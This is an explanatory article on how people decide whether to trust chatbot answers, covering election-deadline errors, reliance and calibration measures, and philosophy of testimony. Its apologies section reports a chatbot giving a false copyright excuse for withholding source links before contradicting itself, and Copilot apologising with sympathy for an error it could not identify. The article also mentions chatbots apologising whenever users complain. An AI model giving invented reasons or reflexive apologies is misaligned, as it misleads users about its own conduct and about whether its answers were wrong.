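# Trust in AI-generated information: how people decide what to rely on when errors are hard to detect

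## What trust, reliance and calibration mean, and why AI errors are hard to see

Trust in AI-generated information is a topic in psychology, human-factors engineering, philosophy and law. It concerns how people decide whether to believe, or act on, answers from AI systems, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. These systems run on large language models, programs that learn to write new text from very large collections of existing text. Their answers to everyday questions are usually right, but some are false, and a reader who doesn't already know the subject may be unable to tell which.

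An Arizona voter who relied on a chatbot during the 2026 midterm elections could have missed the deadline to save a mail ballot. Officials there compare the signature on the ballot envelope with the one on file, and if they can't match the two, the voter has a limited time to confirm the signature. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked six AI models about this procedure in English and Spanish. In at least one of the two languages, every model except Google's Gemini gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day. That was the old rule, which a newer law had shortened to five calendar days for the 2026 elections. Election Day was Tuesday, November 3, so the correct deadline was Sunday, November 8, two days earlier than the one the chatbots gave.

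That study did not involve actual voters. The researchers sent most of their questions through developers' interfaces, which can lack safeguards that the public apps have, so someone typing the same question into an app might have seen a better answer. But "five business days" is the kind of rule an election office would have, and nothing about the sentence would make a reader doubt it.

### How a false answer gets written, and why it passes

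A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. To set these probabilities, developers adjust the model until its predictions fit huge amounts of text, then train it further on answers that human or automated graders score highly. This basic loop has no separate step for checking a finished sentence against the facts. The same process produces the grammar, tone and layout whether the content is right or wrong. After the words "Arizona voters have five", both "business days" and "calendar days" fit the sentence, and old web pages about the earlier rule can easily make the outdated wording more probable. Researchers call a plausible but false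 statement from a language model a hallucination, though the term fits an invented court case better than an expired rule.

Many chatbots now search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. This helps if the search finds the right page. All six models in the election study could search the web, but they did about equally badly on questions about Arizona, so de la Fuente and colleagues suspected that up-to-date information was hard to find rather than that any one model was at fault.

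Errors like this are hard to catch partly because people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they lack the knowledge that would best help them check the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) deliberately recreated this situation. For part of the study, they chose exam questions, from high-school to professional level, on which people without expertise score close to chance. They expected participants to judge an AI's answer by its explanation, since most knew too little to check the answer themselves. Partial knowledge doesn't necessarily help, because an Arizonan who vaguely remembers a five-day limit would find the wrong answer reassuring.

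The text also carries no dependable mark of error. Inside the model there is something like one, because the probability a model gives to its chosen answer tends to be higher when the answer is right. Chatbots don't normally display this number, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, and the reader has only the wording to go on. They illustrate the problem with an invented multiple-choice question. The model picks answer C with a probability of 0.46, a person reads its explanation and puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, and the correct answer is A. (Their experiments found a real gap in the same direction.)

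Links to sources are a limited guide to an answer's quality. In the election study, answers that cited nothing were much worse than the rest, and only about a third of them were complete. Otherwise, the number of sources was a poor guide to quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources of the six models and Gemini the most, yet these two were the most accurate. The sources may also be false. A BBC/EBU toolkit for assessing AI answers about news lists invented sources and links, along with over-confident tone, among the failures to look for.

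AI errors are also hard to see because people often discover them late or never. In 2025 an Australian tour company's website published an AI-written article recommending the Weldborough Hot Springs in Tasmania. Weldborough has no hot springs, but the article listed them alongside a real thermal spring elsewhere on the island. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that a party of 24 drivers made a detour to find them. These travellers learned of the error after the drive, but a voter who misses the signature deadline may never connect the lost ballot with the chatbot, and a person who asks when a bridge was built and gets the wrong decade will probably go on believing it. When computer code won't run, its user learns of the mistake within seconds, but much factual information has no such check. People then get little of the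 feedback they need to learn when to be careful, and a chatbot will seem more accurate in their experience than it is, because they count its undiscovered errors as correct answers.

### How often deployed chatbots are wrong

The answer depends a good deal on what the testers ask. In October 2026, testers on a project for Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products common election questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact.

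Public broadcasters have run the largest audits of AI answers about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20 percent of the answers (EBU, 2025). They also saw some improvement on an earlier BBC study. The audit dates from October 2025, and the products have changed since.

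Neither figure is a reliable guide to chatbots in general, because an error rate depends on the system, the questions and the marking scheme. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI. The testers found some errors in a preliminary round in late 2025 and no verifiable factual errors in the main round, although many answers left out things a voter would need. These results don't really conflict with the Arizona case. The States United testers asked routine questions about registration, dates and polling places. De la Fuente and colleagues picked their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, and they marked an answer down if it omitted a necessary step.

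### Trust, reliance and what a system can do

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance because they observe them in different ways, though the two words mean mostly the same thing in everyday speech. Trust is the attitude that a source will prove right or helpful, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is believing or acting on the source's output, which researchers observe in people's behaviour.

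People sometimes rely on information they don't trust, or trust it without relying on it. A student with an essay due in an hour may copy dates from a chatbot despite doubting them. A pharmacist may think the same chatbot is nearly always right about doses and still look up every one. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, a study of how AI models deal with unreliable partners, Chu and Huang (2026) point out more generally that a reliable contribution can still deserve a check when a mistake would be severe. By the same reasoning, checking an unreliable contribution gains little if the result couldn't change the decision. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict what people will do from survey answers about trust, or infer how much people trusted a source from what they did.

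The standard account of how trust and reliance connect comes from *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See about machines such as autopilots and industrial control systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complicated for its operator to understand completely, but that workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

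On this view, a person's trust should match what the machine can do, so more trust is not better in itself. On a graph with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side, a diagonal line shows where the two match. Overtrust lies above the line, where the person relies on the machine for work it does badly, and distrust lies below it, where the person turns down help that would have been good. A campaign to make people trust AI more moves everyone upwards, which is good for people below the line and bad for those above it.

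Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration, and they add two requirements that are especially important for chatbots. The first is resolution, which means that differences in capability should produce correspondingly large differences in trust. A person who trusts an excellent system about as much as a mediocre one has poor resolution. The second is specificity, which means that people should judge how far to trust a machine for a particular function at a particular moment, rather than trust or distrust it as a whole.

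An autopilot has a fairly narrow job, so a pilot's overall trust in it may be enough. A chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and kidney stones in the same window and tone. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the six models in the election study, but it was less accurate on Arizona than on any other state. How a person asks can matter as much as the topic. In Utah, mail voters must write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope, but a ballot without it still counts in 2026 if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature as a fallback. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the fallback. Someone who had tested the chatbots with the direct question would have overestimated the answers to the broader ones.

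Lee and See also write that people may base their trust on a machine's performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose for which its designers made it. A ship's officer can judge an autopilot's performance by watching for months whether it holds its course. A chatbot's user sees plenty of output but, for the reasons above, seldom learns how much of it was correct, and so may judge its performance mostly by whether the answers sounded right.

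### Measuring reliance

To find out whether people rely on an AI too much or too little, experimenters need questions whose true answers they know. They show participants the AI's answers, some right and some wrong, and record which ones the participants accept. Two proportions then describe the result:

overreliance = P(accept | AI wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | AI right)

The upright bar means "given that". Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If a participant accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, overreliance is 12/20, or 0.6. If the same participant rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, underreliance is 8/80, or 0.1. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones case by case, which would bring both numbers to zero. Someone who accepts every answer has an overreliance of 1 and an underreliance of 0, and someone who rejects every answer has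 the reverse.

The simple acceptance rate is much less informative because it combines the AI's right and wrong answers. In this example, 12 of the 84 answers the participant accepted were false, even though accepting 84 of 100 looks sensible when the AI was right 80 times. Measuring acceptance separately for right and wrong answers reveals this. It also prevents a very accurate AI from making its users look careful. A person who accepts everything from a system that is right 99 times in 100 will seldom go wrong, but their overreliance is still 1.

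Acceptance has a weakness as a measure, because a participant may have believed the answer already. Many experiments therefore ask for a first answer, then show the advice, then ask again. When the answers are numbers, researchers can work out how far the advice moved the person:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a person guesses that a building is 60 years old, sees an AI's estimate of 100, and settles on 80. The weight of advice is (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.5, because the person moved halfway toward the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is zero, though such agreement may well make the person more confident.

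Weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they were wise to. The person in the example should have moved further if the building is 100 years old, but staying put would have been better if it is 62. An experiment that reports only the average weight shows how much influence an adviser has. To judge whether people use the advice well, we also need to know how good it was and whether they moved further towards good advice than bad.

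### Calibration and discrimination

People either accept an answer or don't, but their confidence in it can vary. Researchers often ask participants to rate, as a percentage, how likely each answer is to be right. Two separate qualities of these ratings matter.

Calibration, for a set of answers, is the agreement between a person's confidence and the share of answers that are right. This is narrower than Lee and See's use of the word, and it has the advantage that one can compute it. The usual method sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

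calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

Here N is the number of answers, nᵦ is the number in group b, and the sum runs over all the groups. If someone gives each of 50 answers a 70 percent chance of being right and 35 of them are right, the gap for that group is zero. If only 25 are right, the gap is 0.2.

Discrimination is the ability to tell the right answers from the wrong ones within a set. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from radar). To draw the curve, imagine that the person accepts every answer above some cutoff of confidence. Plot the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, and then lower the cutoff step by step from the top to the bottom. The vertical axis is 1 minus underreliance and the horizontal axis is overreliance, so the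 curve displays every trade-off between them that the person's confidence allows. The area beneath it has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUC is the chance that the person had more confidence in the right one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

where c stands for confidence. A value of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

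Both measures apply to machines as well as people. Steyvers and colleagues compute them once from the model's internal probabilities and once from the confidence of people who read its explanations. They call the differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. A discrimination gap in the model's favour means that the system contains information that could separate good answers from bad ones, but this information doesn't reach the reader.

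A person can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Ana has heard that it is right nine times in ten, so she gives every answer 90 percent confidence. Her calibration is perfect because her confidence equals the share of answers that are right. But she rates the ten errors the same as the right answers, so every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie, and her AUC is 0.5.

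Ben gives 90 of the answers a 98 percent chance each of being right and the other ten a 20 percent chance each. Eight of those ten are wrong and two are right. Carla is completely sure of 90 answers and dismisses the other ten, all of which are right. Suppose each of them accepts any answer they think is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% |
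| Calibration error | 0 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Overreliance | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Underreliance | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 2 | 10 |

If a survey asked these three how often the chatbot is right, they would all give the same correct answer, apart from rounding. Their average trust matches the system's capability. Yet Ana believes all ten false answers, and Carla believes all ten and also rejects ten true ones. Average trust can't reveal these errors because it doesn't record which answers each person trusted.

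Telling Ana to be more sceptical wouldn't help her much. If she lowered her confidence in every answer to 80 percent, she would still accept them all, and her calibration would be worse. If she accepted only answers she thought at least 95 percent likely to be right, she would reject all 100 and lose the 90 good ones. Any cutoff would make her accept all the answers or none. Ben could be far too pessimistic about AI without making worse decisions. If he gave 60 percent to the answers he now gives 98, and 10 percent to the ones he now gives 20, his calibration error would rise to 0.35. But he would still rank the answers in the same order, so his AUC wouldn't change, and with a cutoff of 50 percent he would make the same decisions as before.

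A published error rate can give a reader Ana's calibration if the reader's questions resemble those in the test. To do what Ben does, a reader needs a clue that differs between right and wrong answers, and the smoothness of the writing isn't one.

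## Whether a source that cannot answer for its words gives reason to believe

Someone who asks a neighbour when the pharmacy closes can rely on more than the wording of the reply. The neighbour can explain how she knows, and if she's wrong, the person who asked will probably complain to her. A chatbot will also give an answer when asked how it knows, but blaming it achieves nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this takes away a reason to believe the chatbot or only means that the user has nobody to hold responsible for an error.

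### Knowledge that rests on other people

The question matters more if, as Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence*, nobody can check most things for themselves. He believed, without having the evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor and that relativity physics is correct. He could imagine investigating any one of his beliefs, but not all of them, and he suspected that he lacked the mathematical ability to judge relativity.

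Hardwig thought it could be rational to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if one has good reasons to think that someone else does. For example, a patient who believes a cardiologist's diagnosis may have good reasons to think that she has done the necessary inquiry. Those reasons don't strengthen the medical case for the diagnosis, which depends on the test results. So if the patient relies on a family doctor who relies on the cardiologist, someone at the end of the chain must have the medical evidence. The patient can be right to defer even if he can't understand that evidence, because a diagnosis he worked out himself would be less well supported.

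A chatbot's answer usually draws on the writing of people who had evidence for what they wrote. The outdated ballot deadline that chatbots gave for Arizona, for example, probably came from pages whose writers knew the rule at the time. But a voter has little evidence that the chatbot drew on the current law, since the answer would look the same either way. A patient, by contrast, has some grounds for thinking that his cardiologist looked at his test results.

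### Trust and mere reliance

Many philosophers use "trust" for something more personal than expecting a source to be right. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier separates trust from reliance by how people can reasonably react when each fails. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he slept in one day, Baier writes, he might disappoint them, but he wouldn't have let them down, let alone betrayed them. People who trust someone depend on that person's good will. They accept that the person could harm them but don't expect it. People often rely on someone and trust them too. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper to keep the food safe because he wants to make a profit, and also trust him to care whether they fall ill.

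Trust in Baier's sense is narrower than the attitude that a source will prove right or helpful, since a person can trust a chatbot in her sense only if a chatbot can have good will. Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that philosophers usually treat trust in a technology, such as a bridge, as trust in the people who built it and maintain it. Some of them call the phrase "trustworthy AI" a conceptual mistake for the same reason.

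C. Thi Nguyen has defended a wider notion of trust, on which to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she puts her weight on it without wondering whether it will hold, and this kind of trust doesn't require good will. The notion fits a lot of chatbot use well, since someone who pastes an answer into an email and moves on has stopped questioning it. But it leaves open whether they were right to stop. The climber probably bought a rope of a tested type and looked it over before the climb, which would give her good reason to stop.

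### Giving one's word

Unlike ropes and clocks, human speakers can give their word. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that this gives testimony its force. A speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which makes the statement a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this the assurance view. Peter Graham illustrates it in a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A host who heads for the fridge gives a guest evidence that there is beer in it. If the host says there is beer, the guest also has a right to complain if the fridge turns out to be empty.

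In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Suppose a woman tells a man that it's noon and he gives her statement no weight. If he has just seen her bang her watch on a lamp-post, he may doubt the watch without slighting her. Otherwise he has refused to trust her, and she can reasonably resent it. She also takes on an obligation to back up what she said. If someone challenges the man about the time, he can ask her for a reason, and if she has none, she has misled him.

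The link between taking responsibility for a claim and its truth isn't obvious. In Graham's reconstruction, a speaker would be unlikely to risk complaint and sanction unless she had good grounds, so she probably has them. He compares this to a speed limit. Only the police can enforce it, but every driver can expect the others to slow down because of the police. This is why, on Moran's view, someone who overhears a statement gets the same reason to believe it as the person addressed.

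On this reconstruction, responsibility supports belief because it makes speakers more careful. Whether it does so is a question of fact, and the answer varies a good deal between cases. Baier mentions the strangers whom travellers ask for directions in foreign cities. A traveller sent to the wrong station will never find the stranger again to complain, so the threat of complaint can't explain why such directions are usually honest. Good will and ordinary competence explain it better.

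A more general difficulty is that some people give their word freely and are usually wrong. *The epistemology of testimonal trust* presents this as a dilemma. If assurance alone is enough, an unreliable speaker and a trusting listener can create a reason for belief where there was none. If the speaker must also be reliable, then reliability alone seems to provide the reason. Moran and Hinchman both require reliability in their later writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that it is then unclear what the assurance adds.

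### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a severe conclusion about machines from the tie between assertion and responsibility. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to act, and whoever asserts it becomes responsible for justifying it.
2. Machines can't bear responsibility for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
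4. So a machine's output, by itself, gives nobody a reason for belief or action. It can do so only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that people understand a statement only if they grasp what it commits them to. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper must also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it's aluminium. These commitments extend to behaviour. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but who isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the words without really claiming that the house is on fire.

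Sparrow and Flenady support the claim that machines can't bear responsibility by citing wide agreement among writers on AI ethics. They also offer their own explanation, which is that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse and suffer punishment. They argue that people recognise such states through expressive faces and bodies, which machines lack. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would also work.

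The last step is doubtful, as an example of Brandom's shows. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. It can't defend the claim, and it doesn't know that red things are coloured. Brandom still accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because squawks and red things reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady report this concession and compare AI outputs to the squawks. They add that anyone who draws a conclusion from an AI's output must personally answer for that conclusion. They may well be right about who deserves the blame for a mistake. But if the listener can reasonably infer that something red is nearby, the squawk is a reason to believe it, whether or not anyone has accepted responsibility for the parrot. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that machines don't give people the kind of reason that comes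 from someone's word.

Sparrow and Flenady think that people rarely notice the gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machine. A patient who believes a blood-test result, for instance, is relying on the laboratory. The person who vouches needs suitable qualifications and some way of telling whether the machine works properly. Her peers judge whether she is fit to vouch, perhaps from her membership of a professional body or her record of sound judgement. She needn't be able to explain how the machine works, and it may be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time. If someone disputes a result, though, "the machine said so" is only an excuse, and she owes them her reasons for thinking the machine reliable. The community may also decide later that it was wrong to accept her word, much as judges revise earlier judgments. Sparrow and Flenady therefore think people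 can cover the gap but never close it.

Vouching works better for a blood-test machine than for a chatbot. A laboratory runs a limited range of tests and can compare the results with known samples. Chatbots answer questions on almost anything, and usually nobody reads an answer before the user does. A company that warns users to check its chatbot's answers has hardly vouched for any particular answer. Sparrow and Flenady point out that it can also be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never endorsed and could not check.

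Even a company willing to answer for its chatbot's words might not be the right party to do so. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr observes that assertions create obligations to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays is responsible to that friend for the truth of the claim. Löhr doubts that treating a chatbot's owner as the real speaker can account for this. He would rather broaden the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots than deny that they speak. That might describe conversations with chatbots better, but a user who lost money would still need somebody able to repay it.

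### Learning from things that don't assert

Other philosophers accept that machines make no assertions, or leave the matter open, and still think people can learn from what they produce. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call some machine outputs "quasi-testimony". *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) explains these as outputs that feel to the user like assertions and that the user expects to be true. Freiman has since proposed the label "AI-testimony" for an output that states something, is generated and delivered with no other human directly involved, and seems to the user like something a person would say. These terms are useful because chatbot answers are sentences, unlike instrument readings, but lack the human speaker that testimony in the usual sense needs. But false outputs can meet the conditions for AI-testimony as well as true ones, so calling an answer AI-testimony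 gives no reason to believe it.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. He takes the famous case of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum saw signs of delusion in such behaviour. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. Pretence can also be a way of finding things out. People treat the marks on a pocket calculator's screen as an answer to their question, although the calculator knows nothing about numbers, and they get the right sum. (Mallory grants that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it's a person, is simply mistaken.)

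The calculator is worth consulting because the marks it displays match the correct sums. The general theory behind this is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A thermometer can't answer for its reading, but a low reading is still an excellent reason to put on a coat. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek have extended the idea to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. On their "computational reliabilism", people can justifiably believe a simulation's results if they have grounds for thinking it reliable, such as tests against known cases and its history of successes and failures.

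Probability theory makes the reliabilist's point exact. Let p be a statement and let the source say that p is true. Then

odds of p after hearing the source = odds of p before × P(source says p | p true) / P(source says p | p false)

Suppose a parrot squawks at 95 of every 100 red objects and at 5 of every 100 others. A squawk is then 19 times as likely when the object is red (0.95/0.05). If half the objects are red, the odds that an object is red after a squawk are 19 to 1, or a probability of 95 percent. A human lookout with the same two rates would give the listener the same probability, although the listener could blame only the human for a mistake. Responsibility is not a term in the formula, so being open to blame can change the probability only by changing how often the source is right or what else the listener knows about the case.

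A defender of the assurance view could answer that the formula deals only with evidence, and that a speaker's word gives a different kind of reason. Such reasons may exist, and may explain why it hurts when a friend doesn't believe us. But a person who wants to know whether a mail ballot will count needs to know how likely the answer is to be true, and a reliable machine is enough for that. Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher of testimony, comes close to granting this. Freiman reports that she calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that listeners who discover that the voice is automated still have their basis for believing it.

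Chatbots are much harder cases than thermometers because a thermometer answers only one kind of question. A chatbot's two rates depend on the subject, the wording of the question (as with Utah's ballot envelopes) and the version of the software, so readers need a track record for questions like their own. Unless they soon learn whether the answers were right, they can't compile that record themselves and must take it from whoever ran the tests. Those testers are people who have to defend their methods and answer for their figures. Sparrow and Flenady are therefore often right, in practice, that someone who relies on a machine also relies on other people.

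Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask for more than a good average. Writing from Google, which builds such systems, they want an AI system to have three properties before people trust what it tells them:

- **Competence**, which they would test separately in each field. It includes telling established facts from opinion and speculation, and keeping up as facts change.
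- **Falsifiability**, meaning that others can show a claim to be wrong. The system should lay out its evidence and say what would overturn its conclusion.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour**, such as truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge and readiness to correct itself.

Marchal and colleagues judge AI models by their behaviour, regardless of what goes on inside them. By their account, models still fell short in March 2026, because they were often too confident and the reasoning they displayed could be a plausible story written to fit an answer already reached. They also think good behaviour is not enough. Human experts are credible partly because of peer review and penalties for dishonesty, and Marchal and colleagues want comparable arrangements for AI, including tamper-proof credentials that could identify a system's owner or developer.

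### What a track record can replace

Accountability helps people who listen to a human source in four ways: it deters carelessness, lets people exclude bad sources, obliges speakers to give reasons and provides redress. A measured track record can replace some of these functions well but cannot replace others.

A record of accuracy is a good substitute for deterrence. A reader who knows that a source gets 97 of 100 questions about drug interactions right doesn't need to know whether that accuracy comes from good engineering or fear of a lawsuit. But the figure is an average over past questions. A pharmacist who notices that the patient is a baby may check the dose twice, because a mistake would be a disaster for her as well as for the child. A chatbot's developers may have trained it to take care in such cases, and the risk of losing customers gives them a motive to do so. But that pressure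 shapes the chatbot before anyone asks about this dose, and the chatbot itself loses nothing if its answer is wrong.

People can stop using a bad source without blaming it, as a hospital does when it throws out a thermometer whose record shows it is faulty. A chatbot's record is harder to use because the system behind the name can change. Mallory notes that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has remained the same character while Apple changed the software and data beneath it, so its users may still be judging a system that no longer exists. A chatbot that does badly on Arizona election law may also be good on cooking. It would therefore make sense to avoid it only for some topics, but few users could keep track of which.

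A track record is a poor replacement for reasons because it leaves the reader where Ana was in the earlier example, with the correct average but no way to pick out the errors. If a listener can make a speaker explain a claim, the explanation may reveal that the claim is bad. Chatbots also explain their claims, but the explanations can be as unreliable as the answers. Magnus and colleagues describe an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked a chatbot running on a Llama model for links to its sources. It replied that it couldn't supply any because links might breach copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, the chatbot wrote that its training data contained no web addresses and that it shouldn't have mentioned copyright.

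Some reasons don't depend on who offers them. A worked calculation is as good from a machine as from a mathematician if the reader can follow it, and so is a link to the right statute. People with a duty to give reasons may keep quiet when they don't know something, because they expect to be asked how they know. A chatbot could also learn to hold back when it doesn't know, without any sense of duty. Marchal and colleagues want this kind of honesty about the limits of a chatbot's knowledge, and tests can measure how often a system shows it.

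Even if a source is right 999 times in 1,000, the person who gets the one wrong answer bears the loss unless somebody compensates them. Whether the law will make a company do so is a separate question. Compensation gives people little reason to believe an answer. If a company compensated every user its chatbot misled but changed nothing else, the chatbot's answers would be no more accurate. But a guarantee of compensation can make it more reasonable to act on an answer, as insurance can make it more reasonable to take a risk, because the user would lose less from a mistake.

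### Chatbot apologies

When a person's advice turns out badly, accountability often begins with an apology. Chatbots also apologise often. Magnus and colleagues describe an exchange from October 2024 in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it had given a few days earlier had cost $130. Copilot apologised without any information about what the mistake was. It said that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be and that it wanted to help make things right, and it asked what the topic had been.

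Magnus and colleagues judge such messages on a scale from the philosopher Nick Smith. The categorical apology is at the top and has twelve typical features. For example, the person apologising accepts blame for something they really did, feels regret, and commits to reform and to making up for the harm. The rote apology is at the bottom, such as a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering a call. Magnus and colleagues put Copilot's reply at the bottom too, although it reads like an apology well up the scale because it mentions the user's loss and seems to sympathise. They argue that a chatbot has no regret to express and can't form the plans and lasting relationships that would make a commitment to reform meaningful.

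Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, Mallory's idea that people can usefully pretend a chatbot makes assertions. A user who treats "the film starts at eight" as a claim can learn when the film starts. But pretending that a chatbot's apology is sincere teaches the user nothing about anything outside the chatbot. It only encourages the user to imagine that the chatbot has feelings and intentions.

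By their argument, an apology could be worth having even from a machine with no remorse. If a chatbot apologised more strongly for worse mistakes, and didn't apologise when it had made none, its apologies would be informative. A believable signal that it would avoid similar errors would also help. Both are matters of reliability that testers could measure. Current chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, justifiably or not, so an apology is poor evidence even that the earlier answer was wrong. A message from Microsoft saying that it had found and corrected the error and would refund the money would have served the user who lost $130 better, even without the word "sorry".

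## How laypeople judge experts, and which of those checks work on a chatbot

Hardwig's patient had good reasons to think his cardiologist had done the necessary inquiry. Suppose a second cardiologist tells him that the operation the first one recommends would be a mistake. He can't settle this from the test results, so he must decide which doctor to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. It is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

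Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman thinks it needn't be, because the patient may have reasons of his own for thinking that one doctor's medical reasons are better than the other's. (He could also try to judge the medical question himself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls that approach extremely unpromising, since training gives the experts such an advantage.)

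### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: each expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings by people who certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and past success.

Laypeople struggle to judge an expert's arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders can't check them. But a patient who can't follow the medicine can still notice that one doctor answers every objection and another doesn't, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman is warier about quick, smooth replies. They may show that an expert has thought about the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay highly for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

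Agreement among experts is good evidence only under a condition that matters a great deal for chatbots, as the arithmetic later in this section shows. Credentials are a form of agreement, since a medical school certifies students once they have mastered the methods and facts its staff consider fundamental.

A novice can often find out who paid an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

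Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, but novices may not know enough about a field to tell whether an expert's past answers were right. His solution is that an esoteric claim, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, so that anyone can check it. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can hear whether it starts after a repair. A mechanic who repeatedly gets engines to start is unlikely to be guessing, because there are so many wrong repairs to choose from. Once a few experts have proved themselves, novices can reasonably rely on them to train and assess others.

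### Epistemic vigilance

Goldman describes what novices could do, and Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people do something like it all the time. They think humans have a set of mental mechanisms for monitoring the risk of being misinformed, and compare these to how people behave on a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other enough to stroll, but they also casually watch where others are going and pay closer attention when somebody looks drunk or aggressive.

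On this account, listeners care whether a speaker is competent and whether she is benevolent, meaning willing to share what she knows. Even two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe are false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before.

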